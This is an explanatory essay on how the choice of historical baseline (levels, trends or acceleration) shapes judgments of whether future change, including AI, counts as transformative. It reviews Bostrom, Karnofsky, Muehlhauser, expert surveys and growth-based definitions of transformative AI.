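# Choosing a baseline for judging whether future change is transformative

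## What a baseline is and how it changes the verdict

In writing about the long-term future, a transformative change is one on the scale of the greatest transitions in human history, usually the adoption of farming or the Industrial Revolution. Calling a future change transformative therefore means comparing it with the past, and the comparison needs a baseline, which is the past pattern that counts as ordinary. A break is a departure from the baseline that is large or fast enough to pass a stated threshold. Writers disagree about which futures would be transformative partly because they expect different events and partly because they use different baselines, which they seldom state.

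Whether a future counts as ordinary or extraordinary can depend on whether the baseline is present conditions or present trends. Suppose that population, lifespans and incomes stay about where they are now for the next few centuries. Life would be familiar to people today, so this future is ordinary compared with present conditions. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called this outcome "a radical break with several long-established trends". The world economy, for example, has been growing for generations, and in this scenario it would stop growing.

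### The human condition as a band

Bostrom sorts long-run futures into four families (extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity) and draws them as lines on a chart of technological development over time. A horizontal band across the middle represents the human condition, with a pre-human zone below it and a posthuman zone above. A line can rise and fall a great deal without leaving the band. In the recurrent-collapse scenario, for example, world civilization repeatedly falls and rebuilds, but the condition stays human throughout. Bostrom warns that a higher position on the chart is not necessarily better.

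At the upper edge of the band he has to be specific. A condition is posthuman, in his sense, if it has at least one of these features:

- more than 1 trillion people
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of people with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum
- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people and most of the time
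- human psychological suffering becoming rare
- any other change of comparable size or depth

Bostrom concedes the definition's "vagueness and arbitrariness" but defends it by saying that the rest of the paper is just as schematic. The concession is fair, because he gives no argument for choosing 500 years over 200, and the last item requires someone to judge what is comparable to a 500-year life. The width of the band also doesn't follow from the size of past changes. By his figures, the population grew from about 5 million ten thousand years ago to 6.6 billion, a factor of more than 1,300, and stayed inside the band, while a further factor of about 150 would take it outside. Under this definition, only the level a society reaches matters. A society that took fifty thousand years to reach a trillion people would be as posthuman as one that got there by 2100, and neither would need to have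 altered human biology.

Bostrom thinks the future is unlikely to stay at today's level. If development stopped here, humanity would have reached its final state during a period of exceptionally fast change. He cites the historian of technology Vaclav Smil, who judged the past six generations the most rapid and profound period of change in 5,000 years of recorded history. Economic growth would also have to end. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 than in 2007, and almost fifty times richer by 2100. He also considers particular technologies, including control of ageing. People who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. He asks sceptics whether they doubt that such technologies are feasible or only that they will come soon, since doubting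 that they will arrive in the next fifty years is a poor reason to doubt that they will arrive in the next ten thousand.

A plateau somewhat above today's level, but still inside the band, takes more arguing against. Physical law does not seem to forbid a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would have to block every route to it (biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence), because a long series of feasible steps only takes time. A decision to stop would have to hold everywhere and permanently, and the means of enforcing it, such as worldwide surveillance or control over people's motives, might change life enough to count as posthuman anyway. Duration also tells against staying in the band. If humanity had a 1% chance of leaving it each century, the chance of still being inside would be 37% after 10,000 years and about 1 in 23,000 after 100,000. (The 1% is only an illustration,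 and the argument fails if the chance per century shrinks towards zero fast enough.)

The economic part of this case is weaker than it looks. In a shorter chapter also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) opposed the view that politics, culture and gadgets will change but the basic parameters of life and human nature will not. Someone who holds that view can accept a fiftyfold rise in wealth and deny that wealth is a basic parameter. The size of the rise also depends on which years one extrapolates from. A fiftyfold rise by 2100 implies growth of a little over 4% a year, but the shorter chapter gives an average of about 3% for the preceding three decades. At that rate the world would be roughly sixteen times richer by 2100, though zero growth would still break with either trend.

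### Level, trend and acceleration

A quantity's growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. At a constant growth rate, a quantity doubles at regular intervals, and that interval is its doubling time. Dividing 70 by the percentage approximates the doubling time well; the exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a fraction. World output is the value of all goods and services produced in a year, adjusted for inflation. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that pace, output would double about every 23 years.

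A level baseline treats a range of values as ordinary. If life expectancy has always been under 100 years, then 85 is ordinary and 120 is outside the range, no matter how long the rise took. A trend baseline treats a rate of change as ordinary. If output has grown by 3% a year, another year at 3% is ordinary, and both zero growth and 10% growth are departures. An acceleration baseline treats a rising rate as ordinary. If output grew by 1% a year in one century, 2% in the next and 3% in the one after, then 4% is expected in the following century, and another century at 3% is a slowdown. The acceleration baseline is appealing because growth has sped up so much over the very long run that some economists describe it as hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger.

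The verdict on the same future can depend on the baseline. If output grows by 3% a year for another hundred years, it ends up about 19 times as large. Compared with past levels of output, that is far outside anything people have known. Compared with the past trend, it is more of the same, and compared with past acceleration, it falls short because the growth rate stays constant.

Population growth is a real example. Our World in Data's *Population Growth* puts average growth between 10,000 BCE and 1700 at about 0.04% a year, which doubles the population in some 1,700 years. The rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963, fast enough to double the population in 30 years, and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023. So there are more people than ever before, and their number is growing over twenty times as fast as it did before 1700 but less than half as fast as in 1963. An observer in 1963 who took acceleration as ordinary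 would have expected still faster growth and seen the slowdown as the break, even though no catastrophe caused it. The slowdown also bears on Bostrom's argument, because it shows that long-established trends do end. The fact that some future would break such a trend is therefore only modest evidence that it will not happen.

Charts can hide whether the growth rate has changed. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes the same space as the step from 10 to 100, and steady percentage growth is a straight line. On a linear scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the same growth is a curve that, over a long enough period, seems to take off near the end, whichever year the chart ends in. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) plots 10,000 years of world output on a linear scale, which produces a flat line with a vertical spike. Some of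 the spike is a real rise in the growth rate and some is ordinary compounding, but readers cannot separate the two by eye.

The same goes for a comparison in that book. In early prehistory, Bostrom writes, productive capacity took on the order of a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and the modern economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes. But a large economy adds a fixed amount sooner than a small one even when both grow at the same rate. Doubling times avoid that problem. Bostrom uses them too, and describes a world economy that doubles several times in one lifetime as "the extraordinary condition we now take to be ordinary". In the 2009 paper he also redraws his band with expanded axes, so that it looks narrow and the futures that stay inside it look peculiar. Since the vertical axis has no unit,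 that impression is weak evidence by itself.

Totals and per-person figures can differ just as widely. According to Bostrom's figures, world output rose by some 3,700% over the twentieth century, while output per person rose by some 860%. Total output therefore grew about 3.7% a year and doubled every 19 years, while output per person grew about 2.3% a year and doubled every 31 years. The rates differ because population roughly quadrupled. A forecast of "4% growth" is close to the century's norm if it refers to total output, but well above the norm if it refers to output per person.

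### How an ordinary trend crosses a threshold

Judging by level and judging by trend can give opposite verdicts even when change never departs from its trend. Life expectancy at birth is the average time newborns would live if that year's death rates lasted throughout their lives. Bostrom's figure for the world was 67 years. If it rises by 2 to 2.5 years every decade, the 433-year gain needed to reach 500 takes about 1,700 years at the faster pace and 2,200 at the slower. Similarly, if population grows by 1% a year from 6.6 billion, it reaches a trillion, about 150 times as many people, in ln(1,000/6.6) / ln(1.01), or roughly 500 years. In both cases humanity becomes posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but someone tracking the gain per decade or the growth rate never sees a break in the trend.

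This calculation is not a forecast. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline, so it would never reach a trillion. Life expectancy reached 73.3 years in 2024, having risen by about 2.9 years a decade since 1995, but it is projected to rise at less than half that pace, to 77.4 years in 2054. Life expectancy would take about 1,500 years to reach 500 at the recent pace and about 3,100 years at the projected one.

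The two examples also extend past trends differently. Population grows by a fixed percentage and life expectancy by a fixed number of years, and "continuing at the same rate" can mean either. Starting from a life expectancy of 67, a gain of 2.5 years in a decade is 3.7%. If life expectancy instead rose by 3.7% every decade, it would pass 500 in about 550 years rather than 1,700. Both methods give the same gain in the first decade, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a short record. Anyone who uses a trend baseline over centuries has to say which one they mean, and why.

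### The status quo trajectory

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) had the same problem when they tried to define a future without transformation in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. They call it a status quo trajectory, in which civilization continues in something like its current form into the distant future, but they write that what exactly qualifies is "a fuzzy and debatable matter". What continues could be the state of civilization, the trends by which that state changes, or the way those trends themselves change. A footnote expresses these mathematically as the state and its first and second derivatives with respect to time.

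These correspond closely to the level, trend and acceleration baselines, but less well for quantities that compound. An economy that grows by a steady 3% a year has a positive second derivative, because it adds more each year than the year before, even though its growth rate is not rising. The derivatives of the logarithm match better for such quantities, because the first is the growth rate and the second is zero while growth is steady.

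Baum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary trends, compounded over centuries or millennia, would probably lead to something very different from present civilization. They say it is a matter of interpretation whether the result still counts as the status quo. They note that some forecasts of catastrophe extend current environmental trends, and that some forecasts of transformative AI extend Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer hardware. They also leave open whether today's civilization continues the status quo of 1,000, 100 or 20 years ago.

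For their own purposes, they count a trajectory as status quo if neither the state of civilization nor its underlying trends change radically, and if its important attributes stay broadly recognizable to people now. The whole range of United Nations population projections they cite for 2100, from about 9.5 to 13.5 billion, meets both conditions. A 500-year life expectancy reached by slow steps presumably does not, because the state of civilization would have changed radically even though the trend had not. Bostrom's motionless world is harder to classify, since everything in it is recognizable but all its trends have stopped.

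The two papers agree on the likely outcome. Baum and colleagues find it hard to expect the status quo, on any reasonable definition, to last into the distant future. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years. Past extinctions, the present pace of change and the precedents of farming and industry all suggest that civilization will end or be transformed well before then. They grant that they may underestimate how durable civilization is, but think it at least as possible that people living inside a status quo overestimate it. The verdict is safest over these very long periods. Over a century or two, the period of most practical interest, it depends much more on how one defines the status quo.

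Setting a usable baseline therefore involves five choices. The first is its purpose, which is the question or decision the verdict will serve. The second is the quantity to track. Baum and colleagues say this depends partly on ethics, because someone who cares about average quality of life has less reason to track the number of people than someone who cares about the total. The third is the people and period it covers, since half a century of growth and twelve thousand years of it give very different ordinary rates. The fourth is the form of the trend, which can be a level, a steady rate or a rising rate. The fifth is the threshold, and Bostrom says he picked round numbers for his.

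## Deciding what the judgment is for and which past event sets the scale

The purpose of a judgment comes first because it determines which past is worth comparing with. A foundation choosing among causes wants a scale on which most developments look small, so that the few enormous ones stand out. A forecaster needs an outcome that people will recognize when it happens. An official needs a threshold that works in practice, and a historian wants to know how one period differed from the one before.

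The current sense of "transformative" comes from philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained how the Open Philanthropy Project, the funder he then led (now Coefficient Giving), compared causes. It considered how many people a problem affects and how deeply, as well as the most extreme outcome imaginable, even an unlikely one. In US policy, that outcome might be a reform worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought some causes called for a larger scale, so he asked what the most significant developments in history were and whether anything in a given cause could compare. He thought the answer was no for most of the issues his organization worked on, which makes the question useful to a funder comparing causes.

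Forecasters can use a much more recent baseline than the Industrial Revolution. The Clark Center, which polls academic economists, asked whether ten years of AI use would have a substantially bigger effect on income growth in the US and Western Europe over the following two decades than the internet had over the past two. National accounts can help answer this, although isolating the internet's share is hard, and nobody has to agree on how big a change the Industrial Revolution was.

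The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives a cautionary example for policy triggers. In the 1990s, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. This baseline was fixed while computers were quickly getting faster, and the government had to update it six times within a decade. A threshold that rose automatically with the speed of ordinary computers would have avoided these revisions, but it would not have served the controls' purpose of keeping computing power from US adversaries. What an adversary can do with a computer depends on its absolute speed, not its speed relative to ordinary computers.

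Historians often compare a period with the decades just before it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) summarizes the work of the economist Robert Ayres, who counted five technological transformations since 1770. One, between 1860 and 1900, brought steel, telephones and electric motors. The latest, which began in the early 1980s, combined computers with telecommunications. Five transformations in about two centuries is a sensible count for someone dividing up industrial history, but Karnofsky was looking for the largest events of the past 10,000 years and counted two.

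### Definitions of transformative AI

Under Karnofsky's short definition, AI is transformative if it brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He believed that both revolutions permanently changed the nature of civilization and that new technologies and ideas largely drove them. He argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented, since one of the two happened within the past 300 years or so. His definition implicitly treats everything that happened between and after those transitions, including the rise and fall of empires, as the ordinary baseline.

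Because the short definition leaves so much to judgment, he added a longer one. AI is transformative under it if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes widely credited as the main driver of such a transition
- it could do the jobs that made up most full-time work in 2016, or over half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people
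- it is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition

The item about jobs makes no comparison with history. Its baseline is the labour market of a single year, which an observer could at least roughly check. Karnofsky used the longer definition for his forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He therefore needed two definitions in the same blog post, one for ranking causes and one for making predictions. He noted that neither strictly implies the other. For example, AI could become able to do most of the jobs of 2016 and still change little if law or custom kept it out of them.

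Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare this with three other definitions. Allan Dafoe's, from 2018, is "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". It mentions no past event, so readers supply a baseline of their own, most likely the present. The word "power" also brings in changes that averages would hide, since one state could come to dominate the others while world income and lifespans stayed on trend. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe returned to history in 2019, with impacts that may be as profound as the industrial revolution, but left out farming. Michael Horowitz placed transformative AI somewhere between a system for one narrow task and superintelligence, which compares the machine with other possible machines and involves no historical baseline. (Other writers define it by world output, for instance as a tenfold acceleration in growth.)

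The verb in a definition also affects when a system qualifies. Karnofsky's short definition covers AI that "precipitates" a transition, while Dafoe's covers AI that "could lead to" one, so the same system might qualify decades earlier under Dafoe's.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected that all four are ambiguous, including the two that name the industrial revolution, because it is unclear what "comparable" means. They instead proposed three levels and three tests for telling them apart. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources. For example, getting rid of electricity now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people by disrupting healthcare and trade. Breadth is the number of aspects of life that a change reaches, and extremity is the change's magnitude relative to its time.

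| Level | What the change must be | Past comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | Effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life; a general rise in productivity is one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
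| Radically transformative | All of the above, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The farming and industrial revolutions |

The levels clear up an ambiguity, since "AI will be transformative" can mean a change on the scale of electricity to one speaker and of the Industrial Revolution to another. But the lowest level is flawed because it sets no minimum size. One of the paper's examples of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is still standard, although people commonly think it is a poor layout. Read literally, the lowest level would include a keyboard layout because of its effect on typing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also assume, for practical reasons, that breadth and extremity rise together. This leaves no separate level for changes that are extreme but narrow, which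 is how they describe nuclear weapons.

### Muehlhauser's six measures

Saying that a change is as large as the Industrial Revolution requires some idea of how large that was. Luke Muehlhauser tried to estimate this in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a personal project that grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy. He listed the aspects of human well-being that seemed most fundamental to him, looked for measures of them with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE, and compared the years before 1760 with those from 1800 to 2000.

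He listed subjective well-being (how people feel about their lives), physical health, economic well-being, social well-being (trust, relationships, community) and empowerment to live the kind of life one wants. He divided empowerment into energy, technology and political freedom. He found no usable long-run data on subjective or social well-being, which researchers began measuring only recently, so his six measures cover the rest.

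| Measure | Why he chose it | What the estimates show |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Combines the effects of hunger, disease, violence and accidents | Moved by about 5 years before industry; its later peak is about 36 years above its earlier one |
| Output per person | Reflects command over goods and services, and pays for health and education | About 90 to 200 dollars until 1800, then 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000 |
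| Share of people in extreme poverty | Extra money does most for the poorest | Nearly everyone for most of history, then a steep fall |
| Energy capture per person | More energy makes almost any goal easier | Very slow rise until just after 1800, then a steep one |
| War-making capacity | Stands in for technology in general | 250 points for the West in 2000; under 0.2 for any society before 1600 |
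| Share of people living in a democracy | Democracies respond more to citizens and better protect their rights | 0.69% in 1800, then a steep rise |

Muehlhauser included war-making capacity in his study of well-being because he reasoned that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can move people and goods just as fast, and that one able to mass-produce chemical weapons can probably mass-produce fertilizer and penicillin. The evidence is also unusually good, because societies demonstrate this kind of power by winning wars, and historians have recorded wars thoroughly. He also considered patents and research spending, but those figures exist only for recent times.

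The output figures come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong and are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices between countries and over time. The figures for energy capture and war-making capacity come from the historian Ian Morris. Muehlhauser relied mostly on compilations by Max Roser, who founded Our World in Data, for life expectancy and poverty, and on the Polity IV dataset, which rates governments, for democracy.

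All six measures turn sharply towards improvement shortly after 1800, and Muehlhauser found no other transition in recorded history that was remotely similar in size. The Black Death, which by his estimate killed 9.7% of the world's people, left no lasting mark on these curves, and neither did the fall of Rome or the world wars. In a short follow-up, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser said that most people misunderstood his employer's definition. It reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. The second and third industrial revolutions that the phrase implies are also much smaller changes on his charts than the one that followed the first.

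His main illustration is a universal cure for cancer. By the estimate he uses, it would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less on average elsewhere. That is about a thirteenth of the 36-year gain, and he expected its effects on most of the other measures to be smaller still. He thought AI that could automate most human labour would very probably matter far more, though he had no precise estimate of its impact. How large the gain from a cancer cure seems depends heavily on the baseline. It is more than half the range he allows for life expectancy between 1000 BCE and 1760, but it is close to what the world has gained in each decade since 1995.

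### How well the yardstick holds up

Muehlhauser presented his conclusions as tentative and his list of aspects as controversial, and said that the available data heavily constrained his choice of measures. That constraint might matter for political freedom, where he thought the share of people not enslaved would probably be a better measure than the share living in democracies. He tried to estimate it. At first, a chart of how many states had abolished slavery seemed to match his other curves surprisingly well. He then concluded that the main turning point probably came long before industrialization, because serfdom had replaced slavery in much of northern Europe by the late Middle Ages. Further reading made him doubt that too, because slavery had flourished elsewhere in the same centuries, serfdom was arguably not very different, and most abolition spread from Britain after about 1800.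 His view flipped several times, and he left the estimate unfinished.

Subjective well-being is the more serious gap, since many people would say it matters most. Muehlhauser found it hard to guess how its curve would look over time. People who now live in conditions like pre-industrial ones report much lower well-being than the median, which suggests that well-being has risen a lot. But people adapt to their circumstances, and perhaps most people in the past had adapted to theirs.

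Some of the flatness before 1800 comes from how he drew the lines. For life expectancy, he used a slowly rising line to represent historians' apparent view that it fluctuated between 25 and 30. He did much the same with poverty, for which numerical estimates start in 1820. Polity IV starts in 1800, so he entered zero for democracy in every earlier year, which he conceded was somewhat inaccurate. He also acknowledged that true data would show sharp drops during events like the Black Death, followed by quick recoveries.

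The evidence for the size of the later rise is stronger than the evidence that the earlier lines were smooth. Every estimate he found for an ancient or medieval region put life expectancy below 45, and his figures imply a world average of about 66 in 2000. Output per person, the only series with visible ups and downs before industry, varied by a factor of a little over two until 1800 and then rose about 33-fold. The linear scale of his charts exaggerates the contrast, but output and war-making capacity still steepen sharply around the industrial revolution when Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot them on logarithmic scales.

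Morris's two series cover only the leading regions of East and West, which changed over time. Muehlhauser guessed that energy capture for the whole world would show a gentler version of the same curve. He also recognized that the six measures overlap, because richer societies use more energy, build better weapons and live longer. Six curves that turn together are therefore weaker evidence than six independent measures would be.

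Muehlhauser also assumed that the Industrial Revolution caused the changes that followed it, though he said this was quite plausibly wrong. For a yardstick, the cause of the changes matters less than their size, but it does matter what "the Industrial Revolution" includes. On DeLong's figures, over nine-tenths of the dollar rise in output per person between 1800 and 2000 came after 1900. Muehlhauser was therefore measuring two centuries of industrial growth, and a fair comparison would give a new technology a similarly long time.

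Farming is the hardest case for a standard based on average well-being. It began long before 1000 BCE, and Muehlhauser set it aside because data on well-being in that period are so limited. The available evidence suggests that his measures might not have shown a change. According to one summary he quotes, life expectancy was between 20 and 30 years from prehistoric times until about 1500, so farming seems to have brought no lasting improvement in it. Farming did lead to larger populations and a shift from foraging bands to large settled societies. Requiring a radical change in average well-being may therefore exclude one of the two revolutions Karnofsky used to define "transformative."

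### Surveys that rank AI against past technologies

Some forecasters have asked experts to make the historical comparison directly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 339 of them when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported its first results. In mid-2025 the panel gave probabilities for AI's "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040, compared with past technological events. The answers used a scale from the writer Nate Silver, who modelled it on earthquake magnitudes:

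- Level 5, technology of the month: a leading brand of windshield wipers
- Level 6, technology of the year: the VCR
- Level 7, technology of the decade: credit cards, social media
- Level 8, technology of the century: electricity, automobiles
- Level 9, technology of the millennium: agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution
- Level 10, epoch-defining event: the rise of humans

On average, experts gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least Level 8, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Murphy and colleagues report an expert average of 32% for at least Level 9, compared with 22% among the general public.

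The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Experts gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters, who have records of unusually accurate prediction, gave almost the same answers (34%, 23% and 8.5%). Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to over half.

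Whether these experts expect transformative AI depends on the reference event. If AI only has to match electricity, the 2026 answers add up to a 70% chance by 2040. If it has to match the farming or industrial revolution, they add up to 35%.

The numbers are less reliable than they seem. The institute will never score this question because it considers the answer inherently subjective. The examples are also open to interpretation. The Level 9 examples shown to the panel were agriculture, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution, but Murphy and colleagues' summary uses the printing press. Muehlhauser's measures show nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in the fifteenth century, when printing spread, so a respondent thinking of the printing press would be using a far lower bar.

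The 2040 deadline also lowers the panel's answers. According to Muehlhauser, industrialization took decades to improve most people's lives, even in Britain, so a panel judging it in 1800 by its effects so far would have ranked it low. He allowed for a similar delay with AI, explaining that Open Philanthropy was forecasting when an impact of that size might become more or less locked in, which could be well before people felt it. The panel's questions about capabilities have definite answers, and on these it has sometimes looked too cautious. In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. By May 8, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

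### Electricity as the comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (also a co-author of the panel study) and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue for the smaller reference event. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they call electricity and the internet both "transformative" and "normal". They object to utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI almost as a separate species (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

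Their case rests largely on how technologies spread. Someone invents a method, companies build products with it, and people and organizations then adopt the products and adapt to them. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan's examples were language models for the first stage, an AI code editor for the second, and people creating their own simple apps for early adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think these stages run on different timescales, so models can improve quickly while the way people live and work changes slowly. They expect the effects to unfold over decades.

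Electricity has advantages as a reference event. It is a technology, like AI, whereas the Industrial Revolution was a transition involving many technologies and much else. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that no single technology is a precedent for their highest level. There are also more cases to learn from at electricity's scale, since steam power, railways, electricity and computers all spread within the past 250 years and left good records. The smaller comparison is also more practical for many decisions. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt existing regulation if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional.

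The comparison is weak in that electricity never developed other technologies, whereas Karnofsky's first condition is AI that can replace human scientists in doing so. Such a system could shorten the slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on. Factories, regulators and people's habits might still hold it back, so how far the electricity precedent holds depends on which stage is the bottleneck. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that AI may be less like a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotics. Such clusters seem to have driven the largest transitions of the past.

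Narayanan and Kapoor's category is also very wide. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reply to the complaint that their view is almost tautological by saying it is worth stating because it conflicts with the superintelligence worldview. That reply tells readers what Narayanan and Kapoor reject, but their category includes electricity and the internet, so it gives little help in deciding how large an impact must be to fall outside it.

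The two reference events also overlap. Most of the rise in output per person that Muehlhauser measured came in the twentieth century, when electricity was spreading through industry and homes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are probably right that electricity alone did not produce a change on that scale. But someone who expects AI to do over the next hundred years what electricity did over the last hundred already expects a change equal to some part of the Industrial Revolution as Muehlhauser measured it.

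## Using wealth as the measure

Most numerical definitions of a transformative change use world output. For a single country, the equivalent is gross domestic product (GDP), which is everything spent there on consumption and investment, including by the government, plus exports and minus imports. Consumption covers what people use up soon after buying it, such as food and medical care, while investment covers what should bring returns later, such as factories and data centres. Output per person is total output divided by the population.

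These measures can diverge. A country that spends heavily on building data centres can raise its output for years before its people consume more. Output per person is also an average, so it can rise while most people gain nothing. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

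How much wealth grew over most of history depends on whether the measure is total output or output per person. On commonly used estimates, world output rose from about 35 billion dollars in the year 1000 to 100 billion in 1700, at 1990 prices, while population rose from about 265 million to 610 million. Output therefore grew by about 0.15% a year and population by 0.12%, so output per person grew by only 0.03% a year. When harvests improved, more children survived, and a larger population shared the larger harvest. In the twentieth century, higher output per person accounted for over 60% of the growth in total output.

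Total output tracks how much humanity can produce. Muehlhauser used output per person because it is closer to how well people live. If farming is meant to count as a reference event, total output is the better measure, because it reflects the larger populations that farming supported.

### The case for output

Output is attractive mainly because it weights each innovation by its economic importance. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Anyone who tracked only transistors would have concluded several times that the greatest transformation in history was happening. Some technology is nearly always improving at about that pace, so an observer who picks one after the fact will always find a break in the trend.

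Economic output counts everything people pay for, so it includes slow-growing sectors as well as fast-growing ones. Its growth rate is roughly the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending. A sector that makes up 2% of the economy and grows by 30% a year adds 0.6 percentage points to overall growth, the same as a sector that makes up half the economy and grows by 1.2%.

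Output also has the longest record of any broad economic measure. Economists have estimated it for the past ten thousand years, although the early figures are very rough. Forecasts of output can be scored against the growth figures that statistical agencies publish every year, whereas the expert panel's question about whether AI will rank with electricity or with farming has no agreed answer.

### Definitions based on growth

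Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it wherever it would be profitable. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, wrote that this seemed to have become the standard definition. In 2021 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, set the threshold for what he called explosive growth at about 30% a year.

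The two thresholds are nearly the same, since world output has recently grown by a little over 3% a year. The precedent for a tenfold rise is industrialization. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether AI could speed up growth by about an order of magnitude, as they say the Industrial Revolution did. On the estimates above, growth rose by more than that, from 0.15% a year to about 3%, but over more than two centuries. Few people would dispute that growth as high as 30% was unusual, because a good decade or a recovery from war can add a percentage point or two to world growth but could not plausibly bring it to 30%.

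Other writers have used other rates, and doubling times make them easier to compare:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 23 years | The IMF's forecast for the world in 2026 |
| 9% | 8 years | Kokotajlo's example of noticeably faster growth |
| 19% | 4 years | AI able to double the economy in four years if deployed, a definition Kokotajlo criticizes |
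| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold, and roughly Cotra's |
| 100% | 1 year | The first year in which world output doubles, another definition Kokotajlo criticizes |

Ten years at 30% would multiply output almost fourteenfold. At 3%, that takes nearly ninety years.

Cotra's definition, unlike Davidson's, assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, so a system could qualify even if regulators kept it out of most industries and measured growth stayed at 3%. That seems right if the aim is to describe the technology, but it gives up much of the advantage of using output, since no statistical agency records what growth would have been with full adoption. A threshold defined as a multiple of growth also depends on which growth rate is used as the base. World growth averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, according to NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global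 Growth* (2026), so a tenfold acceleration from that rate means 37%. From the 2026 rate it means 31%, and a long slump would lower the threshold further.

### What price indexes miss

These figures depend on adjusting for prices, and the adjustment is least reliable where technology changes most. The economist William Nordhaus showed this in the 1990s with a history of lighting.

Statisticians work out how much people really got for their money by dividing spending by a price index. Suppose a household spends 10 dollars a year on candles, which give it 100 hours of good light, and later spends 10 dollars a year on electric lighting, which gives it 1,000 hours. The price of an hour of light has fallen by nine-tenths. But a conventional index follows the price of candles until people stop buying them, then the price of bulbs and electricity, and joins the two series at the changeover. If neither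 price changed, the index and spending are both flat, so the statistics show no increase in lighting, although the household has ten times as much light.

Nordhaus priced the light itself, from open fires and oil lamps to electric bulbs. He found that conventional indexes had missed most of the fall in its price, because the largest gains came when people switched from one kind of lamp to another. Wholly new goods are even harder to handle because they have no earlier price, as with antibiotics, which nobody in 1800 could buy for any sum.

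How much this matters depends on whether the baseline is a level of wealth or a growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that statisticians have missed one percentage point of growth every year since 1800. The true rise in living standards would then be about nine times the recorded one, which is an enormous error when comparing levels. The error matters less when comparing growth rates, because the true trend would be 4% rather than 3%, and a real acceleration would still be visible.

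The error becomes a problem if it grows. Free software can replace paid services, as when someone gets legal advice from a chatbot instead of a lawyer. Recorded output then falls by the lawyer's fee, at least until the lawyer finds other work, even if the client is just as well advised. An economy that gained mainly in this way could go through a break that its statistics only partly recorded.

### Why cheap sectors shrink

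Even with perfect price indexes, further improvements to something usually add less to measured wealth once technology has made it very cheap, because people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it.

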